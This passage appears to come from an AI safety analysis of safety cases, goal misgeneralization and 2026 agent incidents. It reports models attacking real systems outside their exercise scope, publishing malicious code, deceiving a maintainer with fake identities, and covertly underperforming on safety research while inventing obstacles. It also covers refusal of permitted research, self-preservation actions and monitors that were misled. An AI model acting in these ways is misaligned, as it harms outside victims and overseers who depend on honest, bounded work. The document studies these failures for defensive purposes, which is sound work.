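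| Coding assistant | An agent changes the settings of a production system. The change passes automated checks and human review, then causes a cascading failure of Google Cloud | Writing and modifying code |
| Vulnerability finder | An engineer in a hurry gives an agent broad access. Its patch passes the tests but contains a subtle weakness, which outsiders exploit | Cybersecurity, writing and modifying code |

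In each scenario, situational awareness and stealth would help but are not necessary, so the harm could happen even if DeepMind's tests correctly show that the model lacks them.

The review team considers all three moderately plausible without additional defences, but this judgement comes from a brainstorming exercise and doesn't estimate how often they would occur. The scenarios also vary in how well they show that harm can occur without scheming. An agent that establishes a foothold beyond its overseers' reach looks a lot like a schemer, so the sandbox scenario is a clear case of non-scheming harm only if the agent acts openly, perhaps because its training rewarded it for collecting any credentials it could find. The two coding scenarios need no concealment, but ordinary incompetence could produce both without a wrong goal.

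### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the safety case can reply that it was only meant to address scheming. The paper's text supports this, and if it is true, DeepMind can fix the mismatch by rewording the top claim. But another argument then has to cover harms that don't come from scheming, and it is not obvious where DeepMind makes one.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes DeepMind's approach to severe harm, distinguishes four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from interactions between many people, organisations or AI systems. The paper defines a misaligned system as one that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" very broadly, explicitly including biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct and harm that the model does not try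 to hide. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm when the system did not know that it would.

By these definitions, an invoice agent that reads the list of cancellations and pays anyway is misaligned, even if it hides nothing. A safety case about scheming therefore covers only part of what DeepMind means by misalignment. If the agent never connects the list with its payments, its behaviour is closer to a mistake, though it may make thousands of wrong payments over several months. Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not exhaustive, and they leave mistakes out of scope. A developer who uses these categories should check that one of them covers an openly misdirected agent.

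A more substantial reply is that people notice open failures and correct them. According to Balesni and colleagues, if a system cannot hide its objectives, its misalignment "might be easily detected and corrected". Shah and colleagues argue that when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk from mistakes. They say severe harm from human mistakes is already extremely unlikely, partly because of this engineering and partly because severe harm is a high bar. For AI mistakes, they suggest improving the system's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify whether an action is safe, and deploying in stages.

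This reply is probably right about most open failures, since harm that builds up slowly, visibly and reversibly rarely becomes severe. But it does not cover less severe harms or the four conditions above. It also applies less well to wrong goals than to mistakes, because better capabilities reduce an agent's confusion but may make an agent with a proxy goal more effective at pursuing it.

Correction may also come too late to undo the damage. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional robotics company that wants a frontier coding agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. DeepMind's safety case is available as a component, but they withdraw its oversight premise. They list code in products the company has already shipped as one challenge to a claim about taking the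 agent down. Switching off the agent would not remove that code from the robots.

Anyone who relies on correction is also making at least a partial control argument, and has to show that the controls work. In DeepMind's case, Barrett and colleagues found no description of who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, how quickly someone can intervene, or how to shut the model down.

DeepMind's premise is about humans, so a person who causes severe harm by accident, under ordinary oversight and without hiding anything, is a direct counterexample. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures therefore count against the premise even though they were human errors and involved no misaligned AI.

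The reply does limit what the examples can show. The review team selected these two incidents, about twelve years apart, because they were disasters. They prove that an open failure can get past ordinary controls, but they don't show how often this happens, and a company might check an AI agent's work more carefully than a routine update. DeepMind could also reasonably say that even the CrowdStrike incident did not significantly harm humanity.

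DeepMind could also narrow the premise and claim only that people cannot *deliberately* cause severe harm without great stealth. Neither incident contradicts that claim, but it supports a conclusion only about AI systems that set out to do damage. An agent with a proxy goal may cause damage while trying to do something harmless, such as clearing a queue of invoices.

### How low situational awareness can add risk

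Poor stealth can slightly reduce non-scheming harm, because the model leaves traces that people can find. Low situational awareness has no such benefit and can make such harm more likely, because a model that misjudges where it is may act on real systems as if they were a test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents like this, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

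The mechanism resembles goal misgeneralization. Attacking a server is the correct behaviour in a simulated hacking exercise. If a model attacked only simulated servers in training, it had no reason to learn the difference between "attack the target" and "attack the target if it is not real". The two rules lead to different behaviour only when the model encounters a real server, just as "reach the coin" and "move right" led to different behaviour only when the coin moved. A model with good situational awareness at least has a chance of noticing that the server is real.

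Lower situational awareness therefore reduces the probability of harm through scheming but may raise the probability of harm without scheming, so the total probability of harm could rise or fall. This matters for a safety case like DeepMind's, which uses a lack of awareness as evidence of safety.

Anthropic's incidents show what can happen when a model is wrong about its surroundings, but they don't prove that low awareness was the cause. The false information came from the instructions, and a highly aware model might have believed it too. DeepMind's awareness tests don't settle the question for Gemini either. Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven tasks are variations on a single problem, in which the model must notice that it can't finish its work without changing a configuration file. A model's results on these tasks may not show how well it can tell a sandbox from a live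 system.

A developer also cannot train only the useful part of situational awareness. A model that can tell real systems from tests can avoid damaging the real ones, but it could also use this knowledge to behave well only in tests. One way around the problem is to have the agent treat every system as real unless somebody has confirmed otherwise. Its behaviour then depends less on what it believes, and it needs little awareness to avoid damaging real systems. That won't work for a hacking evaluation, where the agent has to attack something, so the test environment has to be securely isolated.

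### A procedure for listing harm pathways

To find out which harms an inability argument does not rule out, a developer needs a list of harm pathways and the abilities each one requires. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish this analysis and that outside reviewers make their own before reading the developer's. The procedure below combines these recommendations with the points above.

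1. Describe the whole deployed system. This includes the model's tools, memory, permissions and monitors, and the people who can approve or stop its actions.
2. List the harmful outcomes and how severe each would be. Include those below the threshold for severe harm, because the safety case has to say whether it covers them.
3. For each outcome, work backwards to the sequences of events that could lead to it. Some should involve a model that openly pursues a wrong goal, and others should start with an operator's error or gradual over-reliance. Include delayed pathways, in which the current model weakens a safeguard that would have stopped a later model.
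4. For each pathway, mark every relevant ability as necessary, helpful or protective. To test whether an ability is necessary, imagine the model without it and ask whether the harm could still happen. An ability is protective if its absence makes the harm more likely, as with awareness of whether a system is real.
5. Cross out any necessary ability that the deployment supplies, for example through the prompt or a privileged account.
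6. Compare the remaining necessary abilities with those that the evidence shows the model lacks.

For a given pathway, let N be the set of necessary abilities, D the set that the deployment supplies, and L the set that the model lacks. The inability argument rules out the pathway only if at least one ability is in N, is not in D, and is in L:

(N \ D) ∩ L ≠ ∅

An ability that is merely helpful never rules out a pathway, however badly the model does on tests of it.

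DeepMind's inability premise makes the last step harder, because the premise is only that the model lacks stealth *or* lacks sufficient awareness. If the evidence doesn't establish which one is missing, the argument rules out only those pathways that require both. Barrett and colleagues describe a pathway in which a misaligned model deliberately weakens a developer's safety tools, for instance by loosening the scoring threshold in a safety benchmark. They think this probably requires situational awareness but generally not stealth, because people could not reliably check the volume of code that AI systems produce. A model with good awareness and poor stealth would satisfy DeepMind's premise and could still follow this pathway. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved in that direction, improving on the awareness tests but not on stealth.

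No procedure guarantees a complete list. Balesni and colleagues recommend drawing the relevant abilities and their dependencies as a graph, but they say there is no agreed way to ensure that threat modelling is complete. They suggest involving a diverse group of experts and updating the graph as research progresses. It also helps if people write their own lists before discussing them, as Barrett's team did to try to avoid groupthink.

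The procedure might produce the following table for the invoice agent, assuming strong evidence that the agent lacks both stealth and situational awareness.

| Pathway | Necessary abilities | Supplied by the deployment | Ruled out by inability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays cancelled orders only when no auditor is checking | Making payments, awareness of audits, stealth | Nothing relevant | Yes |
| Does the same, with the audit calendar in its prompt | Making payments, awareness of audits, stealth | Awareness of audits | Yes, but only because it lacks stealth |
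| Pays every cancelled order and records it accurately | Making payments | Nothing relevant | No |
| Hundreds of copies pay the same faulty batch overnight | Making payments | Nothing relevant | No |
| Takes the live payment system for a test copy and sends trial payments | Making payments | Live credentials | No, and low awareness makes it more likely |

The second row shows why the analysis should include the deployment. If the firm also gave the agent a payment tool that keeps no log, the agent would need very little stealth of its own. The inability argument might then no longer rule out that pathway, even though the model had not changed.

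## Recognising these harms in incidents and tests

A list of pathways shows how a model could cause harm without scheming. Incidents and tests show which of these things models actually do, but only if a reviewer can tell what kind of failure each one was. Five questions help to classify it:

1. Was the model competent? If it could not have done the job properly, the failure was incompetence. If a small change to its prompt makes it behave well, it had the ability.
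2. Was the training objective sound? If training rewarded the bad behaviour, the failure was specification gaming.
3. Was the situation new? Goal misgeneralization requires a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different actions, as they did when the coin moved.
4. Did the model hide anything from its overseers? These are the people responsible for the model, such as the developer's staff or the testers running it.
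5. Did it pursue anything beyond its task? An accounting agent that copied itself to another computer would be an example.

The answers about competence, training and novelty show what caused an incident, and the answer about concealment determines whether a scheming-inability argument covers it. A reviewer can often check the logs for concealment, but usually only the developer can find out what the training rewarded, and sometimes the developer can't either.

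A model can scheme without pursuing anything beyond its task, as the invoice agent did when it schemed only to get invoices paid. Asking whether a model has a goal of its own is still useful because the answer indicates how far a problem could spread. A model with such a goal might pursue it in any job, whereas a model that goes too far to finish its task does damage only where the task gives it a reason to.

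### Anthropic's four incidents

The incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems are among the best documented, because Anthropic published a long assessment of them in September 2026. By then it had found a fourth incident besides the original three. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside firm. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine at a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and did not tell them which systems were in scope. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests. In each run, one copy of a model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

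Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, expecting the fictional company in its exercise to install it. The repository removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then decided it was in a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

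An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target machine when the exercise automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the target, tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that this internet was a complete replica. It then attacked neighbouring machines, which it took to be other contestants' targets, and got into one. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

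Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. The model realised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account.

During an exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times later in the run. In between, it broke into an outsider's machine, collected login details and read one person's private information.

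These seven runs are a tiny fraction of Anthropic's tests. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### What changed the models' behaviour

Anthropic investigated three of the incidents by resampling. The researchers went back to a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes edited the text the model was given, and let the model continue from there many times. If an edit changes how often the model does something harmful, the behaviour depended on what was edited.

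| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but took the harmful step about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system is on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative |
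| Internal research model | None | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal research model | Reasoning that begins by stating that the company is real | It always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company is real | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
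| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These results show that all three models were capable of behaving properly, since a sentence or two was enough to make them do so.

The models could also recognise a real system. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the system was real for only 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%. The models therefore had at least some situational awareness but failed to apply it. Good results on an awareness test would not have shown that Mythos 5 would use what it knew.

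One reason may be that the models kept doing what they were already doing. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it replayed.

The internal research model also behaved much better when the researchers told it that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. It then always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

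### Anthropic's revised account

In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It argued that the models had believed the systems were simulated, and that this was arguably reasonable given their prompts. It also noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, which suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

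The September assessment withdrew much of this. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. The company also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

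The replays also made the earlier result for the newest model less encouraging, since it stopped in only 5.5% of them. Each replay covered only ten actions, though, and a long run gives a model more chances to stop. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions are correlated, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

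Because a company that investigates its own product has an interest in the result, Anthropic commissioned an independent investigation from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR's separate October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's August risk report, so it does not independently confirm the account of the incidents.

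### Concealment and goals beyond the task

Anthropic found no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight, coordinated with other agents or had goals beyond the assigned task. The models wrote down what they were doing as they did it. By these criteria, all four incidents are non-scheming harm, so even a perfect scheming-inability argument would not have covered them.

The evidence on concealment is slightly less clear-cut for Mythos 5. When researchers interrupted the transcript to ask whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time. When they described the question as private, the figure rose to 27%. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a network's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools gave a signal that the surroundings were real. These tools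 can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive.

A model's biased reasoning can also defeat a monitor even if the model doesn't plan to. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, compared with about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had apparently misled the monitor too. This matters for safety cases that use low stealth as evidence, because a monitor would have missed the incident even though Mythos 5 may have had no intention of evading oversight.

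### How often the behaviour recurs

Four incidents give little evidence of how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In the main one, a capture-the-flag exercise could be solved only by going outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person and breaking into an outsider's system.

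The newer models clearly improved on Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 was an unusually bad baseline. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, so the results don't show steady progress across generations.

The percentages are also poor estimates of behaviour in deployment. An AI auditor ran the simulations and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often real users give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also correctly said that at least some of its surroundings were fake, so a model that reliably spared real systems might produce the same percentages. Mythos 5 had already shown that it doesn't reliably spare real systems, but it is still unknown whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do.

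Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own tests give some reason for caution. In one set of simulated programming jobs that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. The tendency to push past limits therefore isn't confined to hacking exercises, even if its consequences are usually milder elsewhere.

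### DeepMind's simulated tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has looked for similar behaviour with Gram, a system in which AI auditors place a model in simulated jobs and check whether it sabotages anything. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the auditor deliberately tried to provoke them. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's 82%, because Anthropic's scenario used a task with no legitimate solution.

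DeepMind attributes much of the misbehaviour to excessive role-play, in which the model acts out the part a scenario seems to call for, and excessive goal-seeking, in which it pursues the stated task even when that means overriding limits nobody spelled out.

A few words in a test scenario can greatly change the result. In one experiment, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it, and in 6.2% of runs it acted to preserve itself. DeepMind used a second AI agent to edit the scenario and look for the cause. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced the rate to 0.2%. Removing a description of the model as a powerful AI in a sandbox reduced it further.

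The experiment suggests that the behaviour depends on the wording. A persistent goal of self-preservation would probably have remained after one sentence was deleted, so the model may only have been playing a part. But a role-playing model can still do real damage if its tools are real. A DeepMind researcher has argued that behaviour this sensitive to trigger phrases is effectively a misalignment problem, since developers will never keep every such phrase out of a model's inputs.

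Judged by the five questions, excessive goal-seeking resembles what Anthropic calls recklessness, and it doesn't require concealment. Role-play is harder to classify because the role may involve concealment. DeepMind found more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, and further tests showed that prompts could lead the models into sophisticated scheming. DeepMind still concluded that current Gemini models don't appear to be coherently misaligned. A scheming-inability argument would have to cover scheming that begins as role-play, because the harm requires the same abilities whatever the motive.

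Gemini sometimes recognised that it was in a test. This usually made it behave better, but it occasionally behaved worse because it concluded that the test was measuring its ability to deceive. A low rate of misbehaviour in simulation could therefore underestimate or overestimate the rate in deployment.

### A model that deceived an outsider

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Unlike in Anthropic's incidents, AISI had deliberately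 switched on internet access, so no model had to escape containment.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

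This conduct was deceptive, persistent and planned over many steps, but as far as AISI could establish, the model was only trying to complete the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt had led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still went outside the permitted limits.

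The question about concealment makes the case borderline. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer, who was not its overseer. AISI reports no attempt to break out of the sandbox or attack its own systems. This was probably not scheming under the definition used for safety cases.

In another sense, the maintainer was providing oversight, because he decided what went into software that other people rely on. The model tried to get around him much as a schemer would try to get around its developer, so the incident shows abilities relevant to scheming, even though they were used on someone else. A developer who argues that a model lacks stealth should treat the incident as evidence against that claim, though fairly weak evidence, because the maintainer saw through the attempt. The developer should also state whose oversight the claim refers to. For example, a claim about deceiving a firm's accountants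 doesn't cover an invoice agent that lies only to suppliers, but that agent could still cost the firm a lot of money.

Later experiments weakened the explanation that the model had simply mistaken real people for part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

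Anthropic concluded that the model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). AISI and Anthropic differ on whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness was the reason, the better behaviour might not carry over to deployment.

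### Poor work that the model did not announce

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes the case closest to scheming. OpenAI staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for some kinds of safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, presented as either safety research or research on AI capabilities, and it did worse on the ones presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

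Incompetence cannot explain the difference, because the tasks were matched. The model also hid its worse work from its overseers by not telling them about it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. It is harder to say whether the model pursued anything beyond its task. The drop in quality was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which in some cases involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. A model that quietly acts on such doubts is following an aim of its own, though perhaps only within the task it objects to.

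The remaining condition for scheming is that the behaviour is strategic. Inventing an obstacle looks deliberate, but a model could also put less effort into work it has doubts about without any plan to mislead. A safety case has to address both possibilities. Strategic underperformance would be direct evidence against the premise that GPT-6 Astra cannot scheme. If the underperformance was not strategic, the scheming-inability argument does not cover the harm, and the developer needs another argument that does.

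Open refusal would have been much less of a problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. A refusal may lose the developer as much work as quiet underperformance, but the developer knows about it and can reassign the task. OpenAI says that open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks in its study.

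### Goal misgeneralization or specification gaming

The cause is easiest to identify when a researcher controls the whole experiment. In CoinRun, researchers knew that only the coin had earned points, so the reward was sound and the failure was strictly goal misgeneralization. None of the 2026 cases is that certain, but some fit the definition of goal misgeneralization better than others.

| Case | Hidden from overseers? | Anything beyond the task? | Likeliest cause |
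|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, similarly named company | No | No | Goal misgeneralization |
| Internal research model, neighbouring systems | No | No | Probably goal misgeneralization |
| Early Opus 4.6, outsider's machine | No | No | A broken exercise, possibly with goal misgeneralization |
| Mythos 5, malicious package | No clear sign | No | Goal misgeneralization, specification gaming or both |
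| Mythos 5, AISI exercise | Not from AISI, but from an outsider | No | Goal misgeneralization, specification gaming or both |
| GPT-6 Astra, safety research | Yes | Possibly | Unknown |

The Opus 4.7 case best fits goal misgeneralisation. In a properly isolated exercise, every system the model can reach belongs to the exercise, so "attack whatever you can reach" and "attack what you are authorised to attack" lead to the same actions and earn the same reward. On the open internet they lead to different actions, and the model followed the first, attacking a real victim without authorisation. It was competent throughout, and a clear sign that it lacked authorisation was enough to stop most of the attacks. If its training used isolated exercises and rewarded them correctly, this is the same kind of failure as in CoinRun.

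Shah and colleagues' definition depends on behaviour, so it applies here whether the fault lay in the model's goals or in its habit of not checking. A critic might call this a factual mistake about authorisation, made by a model with good goals. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when the researchers asked who had given the authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. It had barely considered whether it was authorised in its original reasoning.

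The case for goal misgeneralization in Mythos 5 starts with its training. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one when unsure. That conclusion was usually correct in training, but in about 0.025% of training episodes Mythos 5 used it to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. The conclusion was false when the model was acting on the real internet, where the same acts had victims.

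But those episodes also contain evidence of specification gaming. They were concentrated in a group of flawed computer tasks, some of which could not be solved as intended. If a model sometimes earned reward there by guessing passwords or making up data, then training taught it to push past limits, and its later behaviour followed from a bad objective. Anthropic suspects that specification gaming, which it calls reward hacking, is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave a sandbox. It supports this with an experiment based on a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's production models repeated the attack in a simplified simulation, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed objectives did so in 38% of runs.

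Other evidence is against this explanation. The simulation excuse became less common during Mythos 5's training, which would be unexpected if training had consistently rewarded it. Anthropic also searched its training data and found no single root cause.

A successful remedy also doesn't show whether the cause was goal misgeneralization or flawed training exercises. Anthropic had trained another version of Mythos 5 with some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them because staff found that version more usable, a decision Anthropic now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Goal misgeneralization could explain the improvement, since varied training also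 fixed that problem in CoinRun, but the extra exercises would also counteract a lesson that the model had learned from flawed ones.

The cause is also unsettled for GPT-6 Astra. Its training may have rewarded something that discourages effort on distasteful work, or the feedback may have been sound and the model learned too broad an aversion from it. The two explanations call for different remedies, and the behaviour alone does not distinguish them.

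Investigators also have trouble establishing what a model thought it was doing. A bad action does not prove misalignment, because the model may have had a benign reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators who look closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found such reasons, and calls for a field of "model forensics" to examine each case. Anthropic's revision went the other way, replacing its first explanation with a less benign one.

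Outsiders have even less evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The Decoder reports that METR wants a proper investigation to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. A reviewer also needs to know what the model's training rewarded, because otherwise goal misgeneralization and specification gaming can look identical.

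An unsettled cause does not justify leaving an incident out of a safety case. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model says it is in a simulation. Otherwise, evaluators could dismiss the behaviour because of the model's own excuse, and in Mythos 5 that excuse was often invalid.

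## Arguing that the model's goals hold up on new inputs

One way to cover non-scheming harm is to argue that the model will pursue the intended goal on the inputs it receives in deployment. This is a trustworthiness argument with a limited scope, since the model doesn't have to behave well on every conceivable input. For the invoice agent, the claim might be that the agent will pay what the firm owes on the invoices received over the next year, with at most one wrong payment in 10,000. The claim must specify a set of inputs, a failure rate and an end date so that it can be tested.

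Good performance in training can't show by itself that a model's goals will hold up on new inputs, because the training environment can be consistent with two different goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this ambiguity. The developer has to find inputs on which the two goals would lead to different behavior, test the model on them, and show that the tests cover every kind of input the model will receive in deployment.

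### Why correct rewards leave the goal open

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simplified model that switches between several fixed policies. Training changes only how often it uses each one. Let w_i be the weight of policy i, let R̄ be the average training reward of the whole mixture, and let r* be the highest average reward that any policy earns. If policies i and j both earn r*, then under gradient ascent the ratio of their weights changes as follows:

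d/dt ln(w_i / w_j) = (w_i − w_j)(r* − R̄)

The right side is positive whenever policy i has more weight and some worse policy still lowers the average. Training therefore widens the lead of whichever top-scoring policy starts ahead. In CoinRun, moving right earned as much reward as seeking the coin, so if the network started with a slightly stronger tendency to move right, correct rewards would have reinforced it. The calculation shows how training can settle on a proxy goal without any error in the reward, although real networks are not mixtures of fixed policies.

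Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model that behaves like such a mixture by teaching it two personas. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. Reinforcement learning on the A questions alone raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero. In a version with years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. The researchers designed these models to fail, so the results don't measure how common the problem is. They do show that a model's score can rise on one set of inputs while the model fails completely on the same task under another label.

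Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, produced the failure without planting any personas. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on 1,266 of them with reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A during training, so every reward was accurate. On 135 new problems with shuffled answers, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept their high accuracy, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not, so a developer can't infer robustness from size alone.

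The failing models could often still do the maths. In about 66% of the test problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then selected a wrong option, usually A. In one case it correctly worked out a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. A scheming-inability argument does not address this failure, but the mismatch was visible in the output, and a simple check comparing the model's reasoning with its answer would catch many instances.

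Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models further on problems with shuffled answers. This repaired some of them on maths and left others biased. Two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of questions from other subjects, such as biology and logic. That test had only 50 questions, and always answering A is an unusually strong shortcut. Still, a developer who retrains a model after a failed test should check the repair on kinds of input that the retraining didn't include.

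### A procedure for testing proxy goals

1. **List the plausible proxy goals.** According to Langosco and colleagues, a likely proxy goes together with the intended goal in training and is easier to learn, because it depends on simpler features or brings more frequent success. It need not match the intended goal perfectly. In one of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, and when the researchers reversed the ratio, it went on collecting keys it had no use for. The people who built the training tasks are a good source of candidates, because they know what all the tasks had in common.

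2. **Build inputs on which each proxy differs from the intended goal.** *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "distinguishing levels". The most informative ones come in pairs that differ in a single feature. Mishra and colleagues asked a biased model to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so the model was following the position and had no preference for the harmful answer.

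3. **Run the tests and find out why the model fails.** A low score could mean a wrong goal or a lack of ability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* therefore also measures how well each agent does at the proxy goal. An agent that does badly at the intended goal and well at the proxy is competent and misdirected. A pass needs the same scrutiny, because an invoice agent that crashes before it can pay a cancelled order hasn't shown that it would have refused.

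4. **Describe the inputs expected in deployment.** This includes the users, tools, length of tasks and changes the developer expects before the claim expires. The agent's own success can also change its inputs. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples, and to pick up shields while monsters were around. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, during which there were almost always monsters. In episodes of 200 steps it destroyed the monsters, entered a world it had never seen, and kept picking up shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

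5. **Justify the match.** The developer has to argue that the tests cover every kind of input in the description. One useful check is to keep entire kinds of input out of training. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes splitting the intended behaviour into many requirements, each with its own data and pass mark, and testing the model on requirements that it never trained on. Success on those is better evidence about unfamiliar inputs than success on new examples of a familiar requirement.

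For the invoice agent, the first two steps might produce this table:

| Possible proxy goal | Why training could produce it | Distinguishing input |
|---|---|---|
| Pay any invoice with a valid order number | The firm owed payment on all of them | A cancelled order whose number is still in the system |
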